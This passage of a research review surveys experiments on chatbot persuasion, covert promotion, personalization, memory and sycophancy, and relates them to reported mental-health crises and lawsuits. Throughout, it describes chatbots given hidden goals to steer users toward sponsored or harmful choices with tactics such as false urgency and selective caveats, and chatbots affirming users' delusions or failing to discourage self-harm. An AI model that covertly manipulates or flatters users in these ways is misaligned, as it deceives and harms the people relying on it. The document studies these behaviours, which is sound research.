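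Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but the AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders (0.5 to 2.4). The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. Together, the follow-ups suggest that most of the effect fades over several months, but they used different models, issues and participants, so their results can't be combined into a single curve.

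The small effect that remains after half a year is hard to explain if people were just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since few would remember to keep that up for so long.

### Petitions and donations

People can change their rating on an opinion scale without committing to anything, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave participants the chance to sign real petitions on subjects ranging from nuclear war to pig farming. To sign, participants had to enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. After a conversation of about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

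The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

The correlations compare versions of the AI, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. They are based on only 15 and eight data points, so they could also have missed a moderate relationship. All eight strategies worked about equally well, adding between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, which left little variation to predict.

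In the first experiment, instructing the AI to give facts about the issue changed opinions nearly three times as much as other instructions did, but produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, giving facts was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting people to sign. The most effective was a combined strategy that let the AI choose freely among techniques such as stirring emotion, asking for a series of small commitments, and planning exactly when and how to act.

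The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions shifted mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to political scientists' distinction between persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters. The American election experiment had a similar pattern. Each chatbot made its own candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote, but had no detectable effect on how likely the other candidate's supporters were to say so.

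The final experiment in the expert-persuader study measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI, to a professional canvasser, or to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6), and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0).

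About four and a half months later, the same people received another £1 and the same choice. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave, but that did not undo the first donations. An influence that lasts only minutes can have permanent results if the person acts on it immediately, so evidence that the effect fades is less reassuring about actions than about opinions.

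### Could the same mechanism work in a crisis?

If AI persuades mainly by supplying claims, it should have little influence in conversations where it supplies few. When a chatbot responds to a user's belief or plan with warmth and agreement, its reply contains hardly any checkable claims, so the political experiments give no reason to expect a large effect. They don't rule one out either, because their AI persuaders always had a position to argue for and never just agreed with whatever the person said.

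Allan Brooks's conversations are a partial exception. ChatGPT gave him technical explanations, working code and supposed test results, probably far more than he could verify. The quantity of apparent evidence could well have helped convince him. In the expert-persuader experiments, each doubling of the number of claims added about the same amount to the effect, so each further claim added less. But those conversations lasted minutes, and Brooks's lasted 300 hours over three weeks, so extending this pattern to his case would be guesswork.

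The petition results may be more relevant to conversations that contain few arguments. People who already sympathized with a cause became more likely to act on it, and how much they felt they had learned made no apparent difference. Someone who brings a belief or a plan to a chatbot is also already partly convinced, but whether they act on it can still change. A chatbot that helps with the planning might make action more likely as a side effect. The comparison is loose, because signing a petition takes a minute and harms nobody, and no experiment has tested whether the effect extends to demanding or dangerous actions. Still, the results are evidence that people can become more ready to act even when their ratings on an agreement scale change little.

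## Experiments in which the chatbot hides its aim

The AI persuaders in the political experiments argued openly for a position. In other experiments, the chatbot seemed to be an impartial assistant but had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular product, decision or belief. This is closer to manipulation, because people who don't know the chatbot is steering them can't take that into account when they judge its advice.

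### Promoting sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. Software had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest asked one of five leading AI models for recommendations.

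| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

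The detection score is the share of books named by a participant as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large increase came from the instruction to promote and was similar for all five models.

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. Based on the published standard errors, the effect could plausibly be anything from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase, so labels may help somewhat. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran about two weeks apart, as parts of separate studies. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learn from a label which product is sponsored, but not that the chatbot's reasons for recommending it are also advertising.

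The chatbot that hid its promotion persuaded fewer people than the one that promoted books freely, but it still persuaded people at almost twice the rate of the search page. Only 14.6% of its users reported any bias.

Participants could then swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between conditions, so people did not seem to value the promoted books any less. In the three conditions with active promotion, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, once participants learned which books were sponsored.

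### Advice that serves someone else

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advice that would leave people worse off. The 233 participants, none with a current physical or mental illness, each considered three hypothetical situations, which were either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included a product that probably didn't exist and a habit of blaming oneself. Participants rated the four options out of 10, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

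The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the chatbot:

- The neutral version tried to help the user.
- The manipulative version had a secret scoring system. It earned 100 points for moving the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option, and nothing for the good one.
- The strategy-trained version had the same scoring system and a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. It received these in its instructions, without any further training of the model.

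In the financial situations, 61.4% of decisions got worse with the manipulative version and 59.6% with the strategy-trained one, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. "Worse" includes switching from one harmful option to another. In the abstract, the neutral figure for finance is 35.8%, which would narrow the gap but leave it large.

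Akbulut and colleagues ran much larger studies at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment funds and health supplements. Participants gave their initial view on a 0–100 scale, then either had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards. The cards also favoured one side, so the studies measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading material.

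Researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. They told another version to pursue its hidden goal with specific manipulative tactics. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many of the people who initially leaned toward the other side switched to the promoted one.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
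|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The chatbot clearly outperformed the cards on investments and policy. On health, only the version that used manipulative tactics outperformed them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may be because the health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing, and because participants found the chatbot repetitive and less helpful on health.

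Effects on actions were smaller. About 61% of people who had talked to the AI staked bonus money on their investment plan, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. The AI group was also more likely to agree to sign a petition about the policy (about 40% versus 34%). Differences in donations and in paying for a trial of the supplement were small enough to be due to chance. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. For example, Indian participants strengthened their existing views on policy and health less often, but were more willing to act on them.

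Both research teams gave people specific options to choose between. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range of everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. The researchers used PUPPET, their framework for classifying hidden influence, to design an experiment with 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some talked to a version of GPT-4o with a harmful hidden goal, such as making the user more dependent on the chatbot. Others talked to a version with a prosocial hidden goal, such as encouraging the user to seek support from people. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support".

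Chatbots with harmful goals moved participants' beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction, while those with prosocial goals produced no clear shift. Of the two control versions, which had no hidden goal, one produced no clear shift and the other produced a shift of 3.5 points that was significant on only one of two tests. Across the harmful and prosocial groups combined, the mean shift was 5.8 points and the median was 2, so a minority of participants who moved a lot account for much of the average.

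Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. However, they point out that people may already have agreed with the prosocial positions, which would leave less room for persuasion. If so, people's starting views, rather than the harmful goals, would explain why the harmful chatbots were more persuasive. A 10-point shift on one of these statements is also not necessarily a harm, since someone can reasonably believe that AI offers some emotional support.

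### Manipulative wording and measured influence

A transcript shows manipulative wording, such as a guilt trip or a false deadline, but not how much that wording influenced the user. A calm recommendation can succeed where a guilt trip fails completely.

In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues examined, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions had similar effects on people's views and actions. Sabour and colleagues likewise found that adding a list of psychological tactics to a hidden goal made little difference. This is fairly strong evidence because both teams randomized the instructions. However, the tactics did help on health supplements and, to a lesser extent, in strengthening people's existing investment preferences.

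Conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those in which it disparaged another group or cast doubt on people's sources of information were more likely to. Nobody randomly assigned these tactics, so the AI may have turned to fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

Shen and colleagues tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation could pick out the conversations that changed beliefs most. They applied nine measures to all 1,035 conversations. Eight were almost uncorrelated with the size of the belief change (correlations between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the AI was, had a correlation of 0.14.

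Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating directly. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. But the researchers also gave the models the person's initial rating and everything the person had written, which may have included remarks like "you've convinced me". The models may partly have been detecting a change that had already happened.

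The relationship may also look weak partly because detection was unreliable, and frequent errors could hide a real connection. Google DeepMind's automated judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples of manipulative tactics, but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include difficult ones.

The book experiment shows that wording can matter a great deal, but in ways these detectors don't measure. Differences in how the chatbots described the books statistically accounted for 57% of the gap between open and subtle promotion. The features most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them. Outright fabrication was rare. The chatbots chose these techniques themselves, so this evidence too is correlational. It suggests a form of influence that, like paltering, would be hard to catch sentence by sentence, because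 a reader would have to compare the length, enthusiasm and caveats of each book's description.

A chatbot that conceals whose interests it serves deceives the user even when every sentence is polite and accurate, so a low count of manipulative phrases is weak evidence that a conversation was harmless.

### Why choices can change more than opinions

The 22% and 61% in the book experiment are percentages of choices, whereas the 14-point shifts on political policies are movements along a scale. A moderate change in how someone rates two options can reverse which one they pick, so the larger gap in the book experiment doesn't necessarily mean that people's views changed more.

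For financial decisions, Sabour and colleagues measured both ratings and choices. Before the conversation, people rated the good product less than one point above the harmful one that the chatbot would promote. The manipulative versions then raised the harmful product's rating by 1.3 to 1.5 points more than the neutral version did. That is roughly 15 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the effect on policy opinions, yet the share of decisions that got worse was more than 30 percentage points higher with the manipulative versions than with the neutral one. The 10-point shifts in the PUPPET experiment are not unusually large. Hiding the aim doesn't obviously make a chatbot better at changing beliefs, but the choices in these experiments were easier to change.

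One likely reason is that participants' preferences were weak. Most had no history with the unbranded products or fictional funds, whereas many people have held their political views for years. The Google DeepMind studies found a larger effect on investments than on policy, which fits this explanation. Their health results don't fit it, because the supplements were fictional too.

The stakes were also low. Around two-thirds of participants in the book experiment preferred a dollar to their chosen book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. People also had to choose immediately, with little chance to get a second opinion. Researchers asked participants in the book experiment not to look up the books online, and participants in Google DeepMind's policy experiment could not leave the browser window.

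These experiments did not vary familiarity, stakes and timing separately, so the importance of each is uncertain. But *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) shows that a chatbot's hidden aim can still have a large effect when participants earn more for better decisions. Participants chose between two fictional funds that tracked the same index, one of which was always cheaper overall.

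The press release *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (University of Bayreuth, 2026) gives the main results for the 3,700 participants. Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. That share rose to 87% when a chatbot recommended the better fund and fell to 34% when it recommended the worse one. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing that the bank could profit from the choice did not measurably reduce its influence. Among people who chose to invest larger amounts, more than 87% picked the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did after misleading advice from the chatbot.

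Ability and a financial incentive were therefore not enough to protect people. Weak preferences could still explain this, because someone can work out the right answer without being strongly committed to it, especially when the subject is two fees on an unfamiliar fund.

A chatbot could have more or less influence over decisions about a person's own life than over choices about a fictional fund. People often ask for advice because they are torn, for example about whether to leave a job or end a relationship, and a moderate push could then settle the matter for good. But people also know far more about their own lives than about the fund, and they can usually wait and talk to someone else.

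The closest evidence is from the emotional situations in the 233-person experiment. Harmful shifts were less common there than in the financial situations, but the gap between the manipulative and neutral versions of the chatbot was almost as large, at about 30 percentage points. However, participants were considering an invented person's problem and did not face the consequences themselves. The researchers had also given the chatbot a goal. In the PUPPET experiment, chatbots without a hidden goal changed beliefs little, so the same effects can't be assumed in conversations where a chatbot agrees with users unprompted.

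## Experiments on personalization, including online debates

Many people who have been through a chatbot crisis, or watched a relative go through one, think the chatbot was so influential because it knew the person so well. If they are right, an AI should become more persuasive when it has more information about someone. But "personalization" can mean at least three different things:

- Demographic targeting, where the chatbot receives facts such as a person's age, education and politics in advance and fits its arguments to them.
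- Stored memory, where the chatbot keeps information from earlier conversations and uses it in new ones.
- Adaptation within one conversation, where each reply depends on everything written so far. This needs no special feature, and there is more to adapt to as the conversation gets longer.

Most persuasion experiments have tested demographic targeting, whereas the crisis cases mainly involve stored memory and very long conversations.

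### Debating an opponent who has your details

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report on 600 online debates with 900 Americans in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, with set times for an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Software randomly assigned the topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and each person's side, regardless of what they believed. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details to be more convincing.

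Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that participants ended up closer to the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data about them.

| Opponent | Had personal data | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
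| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An 81.2% increase raises even odds from 1 to 1.81, which is a probability of 64.4%. So when GPT-4 with personal data and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a 100-point scale.

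Some of that advantage came from avoiding a backfire that occurred in the other three groups, where people tended to move away from their opponent and towards the side they had to argue, perhaps because putting a case into words helped to convince them of it. Because sides were assigned at random, some opponents argued for what the participant already believed, so the results mix persuasion against people's existing views with reinforcement of those views.

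None of the figures in the table isolates the effect of the personal data, which requires comparing GPT-4's results with the data to its results without it. The 2025 article reported a statistically significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* (2026) that this was a calculation error. They now estimate that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Personalization may have helped a great deal or not at all, and the researchers now advise caution about crediting it.

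The 81.2% figure compares an AI that had personal data with a human who did not, so it does not isolate the effect of personalization. It is still cited as proof that personalization works. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, cites it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data.

The debate format also limits how widely the results apply. Human debaters had little time to study their opponent's details, and GPT-4 had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage. On the topics people felt most strongly about, the estimated effect of GPT-4 with personal data was still large (+64.2%), but the confidence interval was so wide that the result could have been chance. Participants also didn't choose their topics, so these debates are a poor model of someone pursuing a private obsession.

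### Other tests of targeting

Larger experiments have found little benefit from targeting. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports that GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but no more so when it tailored them to the reader, however many personal attributes it used. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a gain from personalization of less than half a point among 77,000 people. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that when Lin and colleagues analysed three of their election experiments afterwards, personalization looked like the most effective strategy, but it made no significant difference in a fourth experiment that included an unpersonalized version.

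*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared tailored charity appeals with generic ones in two experiments. Tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, say that their null result with GPT-4 does not show that personalization can't work, and that better models or methods might find an advantage. Teeny and Matz argue that age or party is often the wrong thing to target because many people don't give it much weight, and they expect personality and moral values to work better. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to personality or values can beat generic ones. These points are a reasonable objection to using the debate results to explain the crisis cases, where users often told the chatbot far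 more about themselves than a demographic form would ask.

### Tailored explanations and a warm tone

Yazan and colleagues tested personalization with an invented case that participants could not already have an opinion about. In the study, 407 people in the UK read about a flood barrier for a fictional city and the budget experts recommended setting aside for its risks. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. Participants then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

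The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but the researchers randomly varied two features of its style. One was contextualization, which here meant explaining the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The other was warmth, expressed through friendly greetings, praise for the question and emojis.

The version with neither contextualization nor warmth was the most persuasive. Adding either one alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. The version with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the version with neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

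The evidence for the 7-point penalties is weak, because they were barely statistically significant and stopped being significant when the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers. The contextualized answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words were not about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. The safer conclusion is that neither feature showed any sign of helping.

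The style barely affected people's decisions. With every version, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget later rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it later approved it. The experiment had no control group that reconsidered without talking to the AI, but the imbalance suggests that the assistant caused most of the switching. It could turn people against expert advice on an unfamiliar subject without any information about them.

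The personalization was fairly crude, though. The assistant announced that it would base its explanations on the person's background, but it changed only the framing of its arguments. Yazan and colleagues cite another study that changed the content, by matching explanations to each person's criteria for the decision. This raised agreement with the AI's advice in two of three tasks.

A warm tone may also change how people feel about a chatbot without changing what they do. In the charitable giving experiments in *Sensed but Not Told*, the chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

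### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind study, compared personalizing an AI with a detailed profile and with stored memory. It analysed data from 992 people who talked to an AI for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days, about subjects such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. Everyone first completed a long survey about their personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI with no information about them, one with a summary of their survey answers, or one with a running summary of their earlier conversations. People rated both personalized versions as much more tailored to them than the unpersonalized one.

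Participants did not feel closer to the personalized versions. Average closeness ratings were 4.16 without personalization, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. Ratings rose by about 0.15 points per session. Given the standard errors, personalization could have added up to about 0.3 points, equal to two days' growth, but a large effect is unlikely. People also found the chatbot more useful and competent as the week went on, again at much the same rate in all three groups. The profile included psychological traits, so this result partly answers the objection that demographic facts are too shallow to matter.

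Akbulut and colleagues attribute the growing closeness to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about personalization because the trial did not randomize exposure. Every group had the same five sessions, so ratings could also have risen because people preferred the later topics or got used to the questions.

The type of personalization did seem to affect some other outcomes:

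- Disclosure. People in all three groups described their conversations as equally intimate. But the message logs suggest that those whose chatbot had memory revealed personal information more often, and that this increased faster over the week. The average difference (3.34 disclosures against 3.04 without personalization) fell just short of significance.
- Asking other people for advice. After five days, people in the memory and unpersonalized groups were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before. In the survey group, this comfort held steady. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.
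- Taking the chatbot's advice. Both personalized groups were less inclined to do this after the first session. The memory version had nothing to remember by then, so the cause may have been the wording of its instructions rather than any knowledge of the user.

Memory may also change how people see a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues summarize an earlier trial, mainly about relationship-seeking chatbots, in which access to past chats did not measurably affect people's social or emotional health but made them more likely to see the AI as conscious and as a friend rather than a tool.

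These are small changes after less than two hours of conversation in total. The researchers chose the topics and instructed the model to keep to them, not to speculate about the person, and not to heighten the emotion. The trial is good evidence that a few days of memory does not by itself create strong attachment. It is much weaker evidence about a chatbot that remembers months of confessions and responds without those restrictions.

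### Memory in the crisis cases

Commercial chatbots can store sensitive information. Tech Times' *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) covers a study of 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory, which found that the entries often contained psychological or personal details and that the AI had initiated most of them.

Memory can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students. They asked several models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a memory profile based on those chats, and measured how often the advice was overly agreeable. The profile raised that rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.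 *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this problem memory-induced sycophancy and tests whether a system ignores stored memories when it should. Neither paper measures whether the extra agreement changes what users believe.

In the crisis cases, the argument that memory played a role rests largely on timing and on people's own accounts. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now refer to all of a user's past conversations. Dupré reports in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* that people who later had crises described the change as almost magical, and some felt deeply seen for the first time in their lives. Two men whose wives had come to believe in spiritual worlds inside ChatGPT compared their experiences and found that both marriages had started to break down after the update.

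Timing alone can't settle this, because later that month OpenAI also released an unusually sycophantic version of ChatGPT, which it withdrew within days after users complained. Dupré also points out that hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and the update did not send them all into crisis.

Individual accounts give a better idea of how memory might contribute. Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur, had told ChatGPT about his childhood in an abusive religious community. He says it later adopted a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth. According to CBS News, it told him he had discovered a new way to train AI, and he spent six months pursuing the idea while withdrawing from his family. He thinks long-term memory is the only explanation for how manipulated he felt. That is his interpretation, but demographic targeting could not reproduce the process he describes,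 because the material came from what he had confided.

Several lawsuits make similar allegations. The family of Austin Gordon, who died by suicide, says that GPT-4o used stored information "to create deeper intimacy". In the logs of his last conversation, it refers to earlier chats about his childhood and interests. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v OpenAI AI product liability lawsuit* summarizes another complaint that lists persistent memory among the features that allegedly encouraged psychological dependency. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o used intimate data to keep people engaged. The Gordon logs support the claim that ChatGPT drew on personal history, but they can't show whether he would have lived if it hadn't.

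### Adaptation within a long conversation

Even the short experiments involved some adaptation. The debunking chatbots, for example, responded to the specific reasons people gave for their beliefs. But those conversations lasted only minutes, while the adaptation in the crisis cases could build up over weeks.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how conversation length affects chatbots' replies. They took 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and had a range of models write new replies. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

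Some of this could be imitation, because a longer history contains more examples of bad chatbot behaviour. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same kind of behaviour, and 100 extra messages still raised delusion-promoting behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relational behaviour, such as declaring romantic affection, by about 6. They found no clear effect on sycophancy. The users' messages came from the original logs, so the study can't show how anyone would have responded to the new replies.

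A longer history contains more information about the user, but also more of the story that the user and chatbot have built together. Jain and colleagues found some evidence that personal information isn't always necessary to make a model more agreeable. Two of their models became more agreeable after reading synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

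The New York Times investigation of Allan Brooks, republished by DT Next, included a small test with a similar result. Reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from his conversation with ChatGPT and asked for the next reply. Both models affirmed his breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation the excerpt came from. Gemini had rejected the theory when Brooks described all of it in a fresh chat. The models in the reporters' test had no long-term memory of Brooks, so a few messages that treated the discovery as real were apparently enough to make them affirm it.

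The test used one man's transcript and covered only what the chatbots wrote, not why Brooks believed ChatGPT. Brooks says his trust in it had grown over a much longer period of everyday use, in which its advice always felt right.

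## Experiments in which the chatbot agrees with the user

In most persuasion experiments, researchers assign the AI a position and measure how far people move towards it, whereas in most crisis cases the chatbot affirmed ideas that the user introduced.

People who hear only agreement can become more sure of themselves or less inclined to ask anyone else, even if their position on an opinion scale doesn't change. Several research teams have tested the effects of agreement in single conversations, and their results conflict more than those of the persuasion experiments.

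### What a 100-point scale hides

The debunking experiments recruited people who already believed a theory, so their belief could fall further than it could rise. A chatbot that affirmed the same theories could have raised average belief only slightly, however persuasive it was.

The same shift in points also means different things at different places on the scale. If the rating is a probability, a 9-point shift from 50 to 59 raises the odds from 1 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1, while a shift from 90 to 99 raises them from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1 and cuts the remaining doubt from one in ten to one in a hundred. Someone deciding whether to resign over a discovery might hold back at 90 and go ahead at 99.

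The upper limit of a rating scale can make a chatbot that agrees with users appear to moderate their beliefs. Answers vary a little by chance, and those near the top of the scale have more room to fall than to rise. If a conversation makes people's answers vary more, the average among strong believers will drop even if their beliefs haven't weakened.

Researchers can solve part of this problem by asking participants separately how certain they are, or by recording their decisions. These measures don't show whether participants stop listening to people who disagree with them, because that takes longer than one session to observe.

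### Disputes with other people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of an AI agreeing with people about personal conflicts. In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Participants read an AI reply that either affirmed the behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. The affirming version of the AI endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

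All participants then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between the affirming and disapproving versions, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right (95% interval) | Willingness to repair (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
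| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

On a 100-point scale, the live-chat differences would be about 17 points for feeling in the right and 8 for willingness to repair. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. An apology or admission of fault appeared in 75% of letters from those who had received disapproval, compared with 50% of letters from those who had received affirmation.

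These effects are as large as many in the persuasion experiments, but like those in the election experiments, they measure the difference between two groups that the AI pushed in opposite directions. No comparison group used a neutral chatbot or went without one. The whole difference could therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite, with affirmation having no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

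*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot. In an experiment on conflicts, with 1,099 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. This isn't a failed replication, because blame and willingness to apologize are different outcomes. But the result fits the idea that disapproval caused much of the effect in the earlier experiments. It also fits the idea that a neutral reply already sounds like approval. On either reading, hearing an objection changes people's minds about their own conduct, and an agreeable chatbot doesn't raise one.

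Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or machine-like, and whether people thought a person or an AI had written it. Neither factor made a significant difference to these judgements.

The disputes in the live chat were fairly mild. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the article explains that the researchers asked for ambiguous situations, so that beliefs could move, and for relatively low stakes, to avoid distressing anyone. This helped them detect an effect, but it does not show how agreement affects someone whose mind is already made up.

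### Certainty about political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, political issues on which many people have firm views. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, people in the first two experiments talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their view, one instructed to question it, or one with no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

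*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04, while the questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points. Comparing the two chatbots only with each other would have shown a gap in extremity of about 5 points, nearly twice the effect of agreement alone. Certainty may have risen more than extremity because people near the end of an opinion scale can still become surer, although the two scales may not be equivalent.

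The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of political opinions, which the researchers had not expected. Their results therefore show that a chatbot can make these opinions more extreme when someone tells it to agree, but give little sign that ordinary chatbots were already doing so.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated agreement from information. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or challenged the user's view, while others validated or disagreed with the user without giving any facts. Attitudes were more extreme after supporting facts than after challenging ones, but did not differ significantly between the chatbots that gave no facts. Praise and sympathy mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. The evidence that facts matter more would be stronger with a direct test of whether the first difference was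 larger than the second, since effects of similar size can produce one significant result and one non-significant result.

People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, though Ibrahim and colleagues did not find this effect in a three-week trial.

### Decisions with and without a chatbot

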